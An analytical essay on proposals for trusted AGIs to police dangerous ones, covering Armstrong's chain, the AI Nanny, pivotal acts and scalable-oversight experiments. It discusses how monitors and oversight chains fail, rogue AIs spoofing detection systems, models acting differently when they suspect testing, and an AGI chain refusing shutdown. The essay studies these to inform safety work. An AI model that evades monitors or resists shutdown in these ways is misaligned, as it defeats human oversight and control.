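# AGI enforcement: using safe AGIs to police dangerous ones

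## The proposal and the survey's verdict on it

AGI enforcement is the proposal that trusted artificial general intelligences (AGIs) should monitor untrusted ones and stop any that become dangerous. An AGI is a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks, including tasks that are new to it. The name comes from *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of researchers' proposals for dealing with AGIs that might act against their makers' intentions and cause a catastrophe. Kaj Sotala was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Roman Yampolskiy was at the University of Louisville.

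The proposal responds to a weakness in an older idea, confinement, in which developers run an AGI in a closed environment and allow it only authorised communication. People then have to guard a machine that may be far more intelligent than they are. The statistician I. J. Good warned in 1970 that a superhuman machine might manipulate its owners, or find other ways to keep them from resetting it or shutting it down. Tighter isolation helps little, because perfect isolation would also prevent the owners from observing the AGI. Some authors therefore propose using other AGIs as guards.

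Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that AGI enforcement is not a separate answer to the problem of dangerous AGIs, since it works only if somebody has already learned to build safe ones. That premise is hard to deny, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion.

### Safety, constraints and takeoffs

A safe AGI is one whose goals and behaviour are compatible with human values. Older texts often call it "friendly". Sotala and Yampolskiy use "human values" to mean what nearly everybody would agree on, for example that AGIs should not destroy humanity or forcibly reprogram people's brains. An AGI could be safe in this sense and still hold debatable views on many moral questions.

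An external constraint is a limit people place on an AGI from outside, such as confinement or supervision. An internal constraint is a feature of the AGI's design or motivation that makes it behave safely. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a near-consensus that external constraints might gain time with less advanced AGIs but are useless against truly superintelligent ones.

A takeoff is the rise of an AGI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It is soft if it is slow enough for people to respond, and hard if it is too fast for outside observers to stop. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that in a hard takeoff the AGI would effectively control the world in a few years or less. They add that "hard" is relative to who is observing. A network of AGIs might interrupt a rise that people could only watch, so enforcers that were in place early enough could make some hard takeoffs soft. But even a network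 a hundred times more intelligent than one made up only of humans might meet a more sophisticated AGI that could overcome it.

### Where enforcement sits among the responses

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute first issued *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* as a technical report in 2013. Sotala's announcement on his website described it as the first comprehensive survey of the field, with 82 pages and over 250 references. *Physica Scripta* published a later version in its 2015 volume. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) came out too late for Sotala and Yampolskiy to take proper account of it, so the survey describes the debate roughly as it stood in 2013.

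They sort the responses into three kinds:

| Kind of response | What it acts on | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Laws, institutions and people | Doing nothing; integrating AGIs into society; regulating research; enhancing human abilities; giving up the technology |
| External constraints | The AGI's surroundings | Confinement; AGI enforcement |
| Internal constraints | The AGI's own design | AIs that only answer questions; built-in ethical theories; learning human values; human-like minds; the AGI Nanny; formal verification; deliberate weaknesses of motivation |

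Enforcement doesn't fit neatly in its row. Other AGIs constrain the watched AGI from outside, much as a sealed computer would, but this approach depends almost entirely on how builders design the AGIs that do the watching.

The survey also covers policing by machines in other sections. Under regulation, Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Carl Shulman's suggestion that machine intelligences could inspect countries for treaty violations, with unlimited access to state secrets but able to report only violations. Under internal constraints, they discuss Ben Goertzel's AGI Nanny, an AGI somewhat above human level that would police the world for a limited time and then give up control.

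Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguish two forms of AGI enforcement. The first, which Armstrong proposed in *Chaining God* (2008), is a chain of AGIs running from just above human level up to superintelligence. Each AGI checks the next one up, and humans check the first. The second form is a society of AGIs that police one another. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, J. Storrs Hall expected many kinds of AGIs to exist, with those designed to be moral or aligned with human interests keeping the rest in check. In 2012, Goertzel and Joel Pitt proposed deliberately building a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence, so that if one began to "go off the rails" the others could stop it.

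Sotala and Yampolskiy are more critical of the chain. They argue that it replaces the problem of building one safe AI with a many-system version that may well be harder, and that finding a trustworthy first link is not necessarily easier than building a trustworthy superintelligence. They see a real advantage in the society, since nobody has to control a mind more intelligent than their own, and a global network of mildly superintelligent AGIs might catch a takeoff as it began.

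### The argument for the verdict

Set out in steps, their case against enforcement as an independent proposal runs as follows.

1. AGIs that police each other protect people only if most of them have goals and values compatible with human ones.
2. The policing does not give them those goals. The goals have to come from the way the AGIs are designed, which means from internal constraints.
3. So no enforcement proposal can work until somebody joins it to a working proposal for internal constraints.
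4. Enforcement proposals are therefore "implementation variants" of internal-constraint proposals, and do not stand on their own.

AGI enforcement requires most AGIs to be safe. If one AGI in a hundred has a dangerous defect, the other ninety-nine may be able to deal with it. If all hundred have the defect, because they share a design or a training method, the policing achieves nothing, and the AGIs might even unite against humans. The safe AGIs presumably need most of the power rather than a majority in number, since a majority with very little computing power could not restrain the rest. A few safe AGIs with the bulk of the world's computing power could restrain many weak ones.

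It is less certain that the enforcers' good conduct has to come from their own values. Shulman's inspectors would be useful partly because of an external constraint: they report through a narrow channel. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) points to another possibility in Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, in which superintelligence consists of many narrow tools with no goals of their own. Such tools could supply the surveillance needed to keep rogue AIs from appearing, without first having to be given human values.

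Sotala and Yampolskiy answer this elsewhere in the survey. They argue that even a soft takeoff eventually leads to very powerful AGIs, so humans and narrow AIs cannot handle enforcement forever. Turchin and colleagues also weaken their own suggestion by citing the argument that tools become more efficient when they act as agents, so a system of services could turn into dangerous agents or produce them. I think the premise is therefore secure for enforcers far above human level but less secure for those near it, where Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves expect confinement to be of some use.

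The survey supports its verdict by adding that there might be no natural distinction between a collection of many AGIs and one AGI distributed over many machines. If so, a society of AGIs that police each other is a single system with internal checks, and its safety depends on its design. This lack of distinction is plausible for copies of one program that share everything they know, but less plausible for AGIs that rival companies or governments have built and keep secret from each other. The argument also applies only to AGIs inside the collection. An AGI that an outsider builds later would be separate from the enforcers, whether they count as one system or many.

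### What one safe design leaves open

The last step of the argument fails because enforcement needs internal constraints but is not a version of them. In the same way, a police force needs honest officers, but a method for raising honest people is not a police force.

*Imposing FAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the difficulty of making sure that every AGI follows a safe design. ("FAI" stands for friendly AI.) The post assumes that somebody has found such a design, shown that it is safe, and made it widely known before anyone builds an AGI. Authorities can restrict access to the rare materials needed for nuclear weapons and the laboratories needed for biological weapons. But if an AGI requires only the right code and enough computing power, some people will build unsafe AGIs by mistake and others will do so on purpose. Computing power may be easier to restrict than the post assumes.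 Turchin and colleagues estimated that the world had around 200 chip factories and thought that closing them might slow AI drastically, though they allowed that enough computers to create AI might already exist.

Turchin and colleagues draw the distinction that the survey's verdict lacks. A local solution affects one AI: giving it ethics, aligning it with human goals, confining it. A global solution affects any AI that anyone might build. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, an earlier version of the same work, stated the consequence bluntly: "AI alignment is a local, not a global, solution." By this standard most of the proposals that Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed are local. Global solutions fall into four groups:

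- nobody builds advanced AI;
- the first superintelligent AI prevents all others;
- many AIs form a network that acts as police;
- humans become part of the AI systems themselves.

A local solution can become global only through a mechanism that spreads it, such as an international agreement, the first safe AI gaining sole power, or AGI enforcement.

The distinction also separates the two forms of enforcement, which the verdict treats together. Armstrong introduced his chain as a possible method for designing the moral system of a developing AI. It is a local solution, meant to produce one superintelligence that people have reason to trust, and "variant of an internal-constraint proposal" describes it well. Hall's moral AGIs are supposed to restrain badly built AGIs made by other people, and an internal constraint cannot restrain an AGI whose makers did not adopt it.

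Early in the survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy call it a "frequently forgotten point" that making only some AGIs safe is not enough. They say a full solution must ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe from the start or unable to do considerable harm. In their conclusion, they criticize confinement and similar measures because these do not stop others from creating unsafe AGIs. The same objection applies to value learning, the internal constraint they consider most reliable in the long run if it can be made to work. Even if one laboratory's AGI learns human values perfectly, that does not by itself stop another laboratory from building an unsafe one.

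Their discussion of integrating AGIs into society comes closer to treating enforcement as a requirement separate from both the laws and the design of the AGIs. Robin Hanson proposed a legal framework that both humans and AGIs would have an interest in upholding, so that people could rely on AGIs to respect their property without caring much what the AGIs wanted. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values in any environment. Integration therefore needs strong enforcement to control unsafe AGIs and keep them from gaining significant power, and that enforcement needs AGIs that reliably conform to human values. Integration also needs a soft takeoff, because a small group of AGIs that rose quickly enough could take control before gradual integration had begun to work. But a soft takeoff may also leave the enforcers with more AGIs to watch, spread through the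 economy.

Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude from this that researchers should concentrate on creating safe AGIs, since integration needs them anyway and the right design could lead to a good outcome even in a hard takeoff. This seems right to me as advice about what to work on first, because enforcers built without a safe design would just be more unsafe AGIs. But they do not explain why one good design would protect everyone in a hard takeoff. Turchin and colleagues describe an assumption researchers often make here, that the first superintelligent AI will act to prevent the creation of others. On that assumption, local safety does become global safety, because the first safe AGI has become an enforcer.

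Local solutions, which make a particular AGI safe, also depend on enforcement to protect against dangerous AGIs elsewhere. Turchin and colleagues argue that anyone choosing among local solutions should consider how each could spread to the whole world, and they include several of their preferred solutions because these could serve as a basis for AI police. An AGI that is safe because it only answers questions, for instance, cannot police other AGIs by itself. Even faultless values would not give an enforcer the ability to recognise a dangerous AGI or the strength to stop it.

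## How one AI could judge another

An enforcer has to recognise a dangerous AGI before it can stop one. In Armstrong's chain, each watcher judges an AGI more intelligent than itself, while in a society of AGIs the watchers judge their equals.

### Armstrong's chain

Armstrong's *Chaining God* (2007) proposes a chain of AGIs with only a small gap in intelligence at each check, so that people and each AGI in turn only have to judge a mind they can still understand. He kept the gaps small because he granted that the idea of limited humans guiding a supremely intelligent AI seems ridiculous. Once the chain reaches a superintelligence, that AGI works out the likely consequences of different moral systems, and people decide whether they find those consequences acceptable.

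This division of work relies on Armstrong's view that people are very bad at predicting the consequences of some decisions but good at judging whether those consequences are sound. Armstrong wrote in a talk abstract that his approach reduces the hard problem of friendliness to the "somewhat easier problem of trust". Nobody has to write down a complete theory of human values before the chain starts.

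Armstrong listed several ways in which the chain might fail. The Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining*, a wiki page about his proposal, gives his response to each:

- If an AGI at any level reports that it is untrustworthy, or another AGI reports this about it, people collect diagnostic information and start again from scratch. They also start again if the chain passes its checks but then acts in an untrustworthy way.
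- If the chain refuses to let people shut it down and is able to prevent them, they can only negotiate.
- If the chain keeps failing, or an AGI reports that the checks slow it too much for further progress, people must either accept that limit or accept an AGI they can't trust.
- If the chain breaks without anyone noticing, humanity is probably doomed.

The chain is also slow. Each AGI can improve on its maker only as far as its maker can understand, and every restart goes back to an AGI that humans can understand. A developer who skipped the checks would probably get ahead.

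Sotala and Yampolskiy say the chain needs a trustworthy first link, and they mention two ways it could break further up. Communication along the chain might fail, or a watcher might misread the mind of a smarter AGI. Misreading seems the most serious of these problems, because every link repeats, on a smaller scale, the original difficulty of judging a superior mind.

An AI should be easier to supervise when the gap in capability between it and its overseer is smaller. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, assumes that supervision becomes harder as the supervised system's lead grows. It also assumes that AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort. Armstrong's chain needs the same assumption, because if the next AGI that anyone can build is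 far more intelligent than the last trusted one, no suitable overseer exists for it.

### The odds of an unbroken chain

If each link judges correctly with probability *p*, and errors at different links are independent, then all *n* links judge correctly with probability *p*^*n*. For ten links, this is about 0.60 if *p* is 0.95 and about 0.90 if *p* is 0.99. To reach 0.99 for the whole chain, *p* would need to be about 0.999.

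This calculation treats all errors alike, but a false alarm only forces a restart, while a missed danger could be catastrophic. The risk of a missed danger also depends on what share of new AGIs are dangerous. If one in ten is dangerous and each watcher misses one dangerous AGI in twenty, a dangerous AGI gets through at about one link in 200. The probability that none gets through in ten links is then about 0.95. A training method that made most AGIs dangerous would remove much of this advantage.

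The watchers' errors may not be independent, since they could share a design or training data. In a chain, this improves the odds. If all ten watchers with *p* = 0.95 succeed or fail together, the chain holds with probability 0.95, compared with 0.60 if their errors are independent. Shared flaws are harmful when several watchers check the same AGI. Two watchers that each miss 5% of dangerous AGIs will both miss only 0.25% of them if their errors are independent, but 5% if they always miss the same ones.

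The calculation also holds *p* fixed, although adding links makes each gap smaller and so each judgement easier. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They modelled scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, as a game between a watcher and a usually more capable opponent that tries to defeat the watcher.

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another is expected to win about 91% of the time. The researchers then gave each model two more ratings for every game, one as a watcher and one as an opponent, and estimated how these ratings change with general ability.

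| Game | The watcher's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy | Watchers improve faster than opponents | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden fault in a program | Opponents improve faster than watchers | 10.0% |
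| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | Monitors improve, escaping AIs mostly do not | 9.4% |

These figures are low, even though they assume the best number of steps for each game. The result for Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. But the estimates are rough. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so Engels and colleagues couldn't directly test a gap of 400 points. They ran only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for longer chains by multiplying the probabilities, which assumes that the steps are independent. The opponents in the games were ordinary models instructed to deceive, and might behave differently from an AGI with dangerous goals of its own.

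The best number of steps depends on who has the advantage when watcher and opponent are equally able. In the simplest case, where both game ratings rise point for point with general ability, Engels and colleagues' formula for the chance that all *n* steps succeed is

p(n) = (1 + 10^((a + g/n)/400))^(−n)

Here *g* is the total gap in general ability between the first watcher and the final opponent, and *a* is the opponent's lead in the game at equal ability. If the watcher leads, *a* is negative. For a total gap of 800 points, the formula gives these chances of success:

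| Steps | Neither side leads at equal ability | Watcher leads by 400 points at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

Extra links therefore help only if catching a deceiver is easier than deceiving a watcher of the same ability. If the two are equally hard, each link adds another contest that the watcher will probably lose. Even if the watcher has a large advantage, each additional link eventually adds more risk than it removes.

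The best number of steps also depends on the game. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where watchers gain more from general ability than opponents do, it rises with the gap in ability. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, and one step is best when the gap is large. How well Armstrong's chain would work therefore depends on which kind of game checking an AGI resembles. The Backdoor Code result is a little less discouraging than it looks, because the more capable models were more likely to write a working program that contained the intended fault, but were no better at hiding it.

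### Helping a weaker judge

A weak judge can work with a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming and logic problems and argue for its answers. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. They compared this with a procedure that gave the judge only the defence of the answer.

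In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The score rose mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

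This is encouraging for enforcement, since a human or a weaker AGI could judge better with a capable critic's help. But the critic was as capable as the model it criticised, and the strong model was defending answers it had reached itself, not trying to deceive anyone. A copy of a dangerous AGI used as a critic might share its flaw or withhold what it finds.

The best form of help may also depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two strong models work through their disagreements step by step and reach a consensus. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the consensus than with a debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These results come from a single pair of strong models. If they hold more widely, people overseeing AGIs far more capable than themselves might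 judge better with a consensus than with a debate, but they would depend more on the AGIs not agreeing on something false.

A weaker overseer can be useful without reaching a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticised a strong model's answers and the strong model revised them. This improved the strong model's performance, even though the weak model did not have to solve or judge the whole task. The method depends on the overseen AI making good use of criticism, so it is more relevant to improving a cooperative AGI than to catching a dangerous one.

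### Inspection among equals

An AGI judging another of roughly equal intelligence would not have to assess a much more capable mind. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, argued that their proposed community of AGIs would police itself better if its members could easily inspect and understand much of what was in each other's minds. A watcher that sees only behaviour may not learn of a change in goals until the other AGI acts on it, which could leave little time to respond.

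Goertzel and Pitt therefore favoured AGIs with explicit knowledge representation, which store much of what they know in a form that other programs can read. Their ideal in this respect was Cyc, which represents knowledge in formal logic with a standard set of concepts, so any copy could follow another's reasoning fairly easily. But Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that most AGI researchers doubted a fully explicit system could reach advanced AGI with a feasible amount of computing power.

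Goertzel and Pitt's project, OpenCog, combined logical statements with a component closer to a neural network. Each copy of OpenCog would learn concepts from its own experience, some of which might have no simple equivalent in a shared language. They planned a translation scheme called Psynese, which would convert one copy's thoughts into the "mental language" of another, but had not built it when they wrote the paper.

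Even if Psynese had worked, it would have applied only to copies of OpenCog. An enforcer also has to judge AGIs from other developers, who may not want to make their systems readable.

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which store what they have learned as arrays of numbers, with no labels for the concepts. So one network cannot simply read another's beliefs and goals, the way copies of Cyc could. A watcher can still examine a model's actions, its written reasoning, and its internal states, which researchers can partly decode.

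Explicit logic can still help if the watcher uses it to judge actions. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested judges and agents of four sizes, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), on records of deceptive behaviour. Ordinary language-model judges became less accurate as the agents grew larger. In the alternative method, the judge only picked out facts from the record, and a logic program combined them by strict rules. Even the smallest judge using this method did far better against the largest agents than the best ordinary judge. The method suits rules that people can state precisely, such as a ban on an agent claiming to have done work that it did not do. It is much harder to write such rules for whether an AGI's goals are compatible with human values.

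It is already typical for developers to have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's researchers track how easily such monitors could catch a model's misbehaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

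Models also often suspect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Partial readings of a model's internal states can reveal some of this suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the forum user cheema, discusses such readings from the AI company Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for decoding internal states reviewed each audit, and a judge scored the findings. In 43% of the audits, the score indicated that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and had let this affect a substantive choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, a watcher cannot tell how much to discount a good test result.

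## How a safe AGI could stop a dangerous one

Even after a watcher has correctly judged an AGI to be dangerous, something still has to stop it. Some writers would have one powerful AI prevent anyone from building dangerous rivals, while others would rely on many AIs to contain a rogue after it appeared. A more modest use of AI is to make attacks fail, or to check that countries keep to a treaty.

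### One AI in charge

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) described a lone enforcer. His AGI Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control self-driving cars, robot factories, automated buildings and a huge force of robots.

The makers of Goertzel's AI Nanny would build in its goals. It would have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other tasks, which include helping to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against raising its own intelligence quickly, and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary, it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. People would use the delay to work out what kind of superintelligence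 they wanted. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also allowed for a Nanny that would hold off superintelligence forever.

Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever greater damage, and that humans will be less and less able to keep watch. He also assumed that a Nanny is much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger cite an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making the Nanny safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Goertzel answered that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it redesigns itself, and the Nanny would not redesign itself. But he also suggested that the Nanny might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. People would have to get the goals of such a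 mind right even if it never changed.

Turchin and Denkenberger therefore consider weaker versions, such as a surveillance system with little intelligence that only enforces a ban on self-improving AI. They hope such a system could be strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control.

When asked how the Nanny would notice a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison works for unaided human inventors, but less well for a group that already has a capable AGI helping it hide.

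### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act could be over in a day, whereas the Nanny might govern for two centuries. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, a reference page on AI alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately narrow, or "guarded", because researchers may be tempted to call their work pivotal because of a long chain of indirect benefits. Neither curing cancer nor raising the chance of a good future from 50% to 51% qualifies.

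"Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes as well as good events. By late 2021, researchers used it only for good events that secure a win or make one much more likely.

One candidate on Arbital's list is a limited AGI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising. In another example, an AGI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers would have about 27 years to work on making AGI safe for each day that passed, and they would not have to police anybody.

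*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) discusses Yudkowsky's best-known example, in which an AGI burns all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. Yudkowsky doesn't think a gentler act would be enough. In his view, any AGI that is safe because it is weak is also too weak to prevent others from building a dangerous one.

A pivotal act is meant to change the situation once, whereas policing has to continue for as long as anyone could build a dangerous AGI. The GPU example blurs this difference because factories could make more chips. The AGI would have to keep stopping them, which is policing, or people would have to use the delay to find a lasting solution. Arbital counts a world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of a pivotal act.

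### Acting alone and acting together

Turchin and Denkenberger write that if the first AGI were American and had to stop a Chinese one, its intervention would be an act of war under international law. A country that learned of the plan might launch a nuclear strike before the AGI was finished. They compare this to the strategist Herman Kahn's remark that merely building a doomsday bomb could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. If the rival AGI were well advanced, it would resist, and humanity could perish in the war between the two.

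Goertzel conceded that his Nanny would need something like a world government. Either one party would install it without asking the others, or the most powerful governments would cooperate far more than they do now. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders saw how great the risks were. Turchin and Denkenberger outline a mix of the two, in which most countries join peacefully and then force the rest to comply.

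Daniel Dewey distinguishes between a proactive AI, which prevents others from building AIs, and a reactive one, which only limits other AIs' fast takeoffs or makes them safe. A reactive enforcer would leave most foreign projects alone and so give their governments less reason to strike first, but it would have much less time to act.

Critch argues that a laboratory does harm just by planning to burn everyone's GPUs. Other laboratories will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and they will race to build AGI first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive might reasonably worry that they would one day turn an AGI on the company.

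Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no act is both strong enough to work and weak enough to be safe for that reason alone, but he sees this as a reason for no single actor to attempt such an act. He prefers a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change. His example is a much more secure internet combined with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters, which would shut down any hardware that appeared to be running rogue AIs. One group might design the emitters while others installed them in their own territories. He acknowledges that the coordination would be very difficult and that the example would need many improvements to be adequate.

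In the comments on Critch's post, Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

This is a fair criticism of the example. An emitter that fires in a country that never agreed to it carries the same risk of war, and another commenter pointed out that a false alarm could also start one. But Critch's argument about races still holds, because rivals have less to fear from a system they help to run.

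According to another comment, software that can recognise rogue AIs is complex enough to hack, because it must process many kinds of data and receive regular updates. A rogue AI could keep the alarm from sounding, or send back false signals that the emitters had fired.

### Many AIs against one rogue

Turchin and Denkenberger describe a network of AIs that acts as "AI police" and prevents any single AI from growing without limit. They compare it to the human body, whose roughly 30 trillion cells provide several layers of defence against cancer, the unlimited growth of one cell. The network's combined intelligence would greatly exceed that of any rogue AI. Its members would also have different values, so a mistake in one AI's goals would not necessarily be repeated in all of them.

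The analogy is weakest on timing. A body can lose many cells while its immune system responds, but Turchin and Denkenberger note that one dangerous AI might kill everyone with a single local action, such as making an engineered virus or a very large cobalt bomb. The policing AGIs would have to watch closely enough to catch the preparations.

Such a network might grow out of open research. When OpenAI's founders announced the company in 2015, they wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Turchin and Denkenberger base an argument for AI police on this idea, though they say the argument isn't necessarily OpenAI's position. They argue that if many teams share their ideas, data and results, none gets far ahead, and several AGIs appear at about the same time and balance one another. Outsiders fall behind because they lack the shared knowledge. Secrecy also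 becomes a warning sign, as it was in 1939, when German scientists stopped publishing about uranium.

Nick Bostrom objected that openness could speed up dangerous research. A would-be rogue could also use what the others published without sharing its own work. Bostrom, Armstrong and Shulman had earlier modelled a race between AI teams and found less risk when there were fewer teams and when they did not know their own or each other's capabilities. An open network needs many teams that do know these capabilities.

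The two arguments are compatible, since Bostrom's is about how safe the first AGIs are and Turchin and Denkenberger's is about what happens afterwards. Openness could make a rogue AGI more likely and also leave the world with more AIs to oppose it. Whether openness is worth the added risk depends partly on how long those AIs would stay ahead of the rogue.

### How long a head start lasts

A simple calculation illustrates the problem of a fast takeoff. Suppose the enforcers start with R times the rogue's capability. Theirs doubles every D months and the rogue's doubles every d months, where d is less than D. If the rogue's starting capability is 1, then after t months it has 2^(t/d) and the enforcers have R × 2^(t/D). The rogue catches up when these are equal, which happens at

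t = log2(R) / (1/d − 1/D)

If the enforcers' capability doubles every 12 months, their lead lasts this long:

| Enforcers' initial lead | Rogue doubles every 6 months | Rogue doubles every month | Rogue doubles every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 3.6 months | 3.3 days |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 7.2 months | 6.7 days |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 years | 14.5 months | 13.3 days |

These figures are only illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that capability can be measured as a single number, that both sides grow steadily, that nobody interferes with the rogue, that the enforcers never learn its methods, and that they can win until it catches up. If the enforcers need a tenfold advantage to be sure of winning, a hundredfold lead over a rogue whose capability doubles every month gives them only 3.6 months, and some of that time will pass before they notice that the takeoff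 has begun.

A larger initial lead helps surprisingly little, because squaring the lead only doubles how long it lasts. The enforcers' own growth matters much more in a slow contest than in a fast one. Suppose a Nanny with a hundredfold lead did not improve at all, an extreme version of the inhibition that Goertzel wanted. Against a rogue that doubled every six months, its lead would last 3.3 years instead of 6.6. Against one that doubled every month, the lead would be less than three weeks shorter.

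The enforcers would do better to slow the dangerous AGI's growth. Sotala and Yampolskiy list three ways in which AGIs could suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent: a breakthrough that lets them run on much less hardware, AGIs using fast hardware to design even faster hardware, and software that improves itself at an increasing rate. Better hardware requires factories, which enforcers could watch. Software improvements are easier to hide, and a breakthrough in efficiency could eliminate much of the enforcers' lead at once.

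Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that the network could use up the easy routes to growth, for instance by buying hardware before a rogue AGI could get it. This would make d longer in the formula.

The rogue's faster growth is an assumption. Enforcers with more computers and researchers might well improve faster, in which case the rogue would never catch up. But their owners might slow them down for safety checks, or refuse to devote most of the economy to making computers and robots. A rogue wouldn't limit itself in these ways, though it might have to grow slowly to stay hidden.

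### Attack and defence

Defensive AI would make attacks fail without first disabling the AIs that might carry them out. This avoids most of the problems of acting across borders, since a country can repair its own software or look for new diseases without threatening anyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls for "defensive acceleration", which means developing defensive technologies faster than offensive ones.

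Software shows why the balance between attack and defense is hard to predict. An AI that finds flaws in programs is useful to both sides. A program's maintainers can use it to find flaws before release, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the maintainers missed, or one important computer whose owner never installed the fix.

Weak early attempts by rogue AIs might also give people a chance to improve their defences before facing a stronger opponent. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons why the first AIs to go rogue may be no stronger than humanity, or even weaker. An AI that expects its developers to replace it might prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. Others might overestimate their strength, or want something short of world control. These early attempts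 would not help against an AGI patient enough to wait.

Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the good AGIs may lack resources. In another post, which the forum user Max Ra quoted in a comment, Byrnes listed further advantages of a rogue AGI. It can steal, lie, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and it doesn't need different groups of people to agree.

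The law may also restrict the defender. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* includes the objection that an AI which follows its owners' intentions must obey the law, because the owners would be liable for what it did. It might not be allowed to stop a dangerous AI, and if it broke the law to do so, the public might turn against it. Governments could give defensive AIs special powers, as they do with police forces, but they would have to do so before an emergency.

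Byrnes thought that better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society were unlikely to be enough. He considered three extreme measures more likely to work: forcibly preventing all AGIs, defending the world with friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction, or building a massive defence system. This conclusion seems strongest for threats such as engineered pandemics, where one success could be catastrophic and a vaccine takes time to make and distribute. It is weaker for attacks on computers, where defenders can prepare repairs and backups in advance. Defensive AI could therefore reduce the ways a rogue AGI might win, but it would have to block every catastrophic one to make enforcement unnecessary.

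Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that states intervene before such a contest can begin. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could still use current, safe AI. Since the members would not trust one another, the agreement would depend heavily on verification.

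### AI inspectors for a treaty

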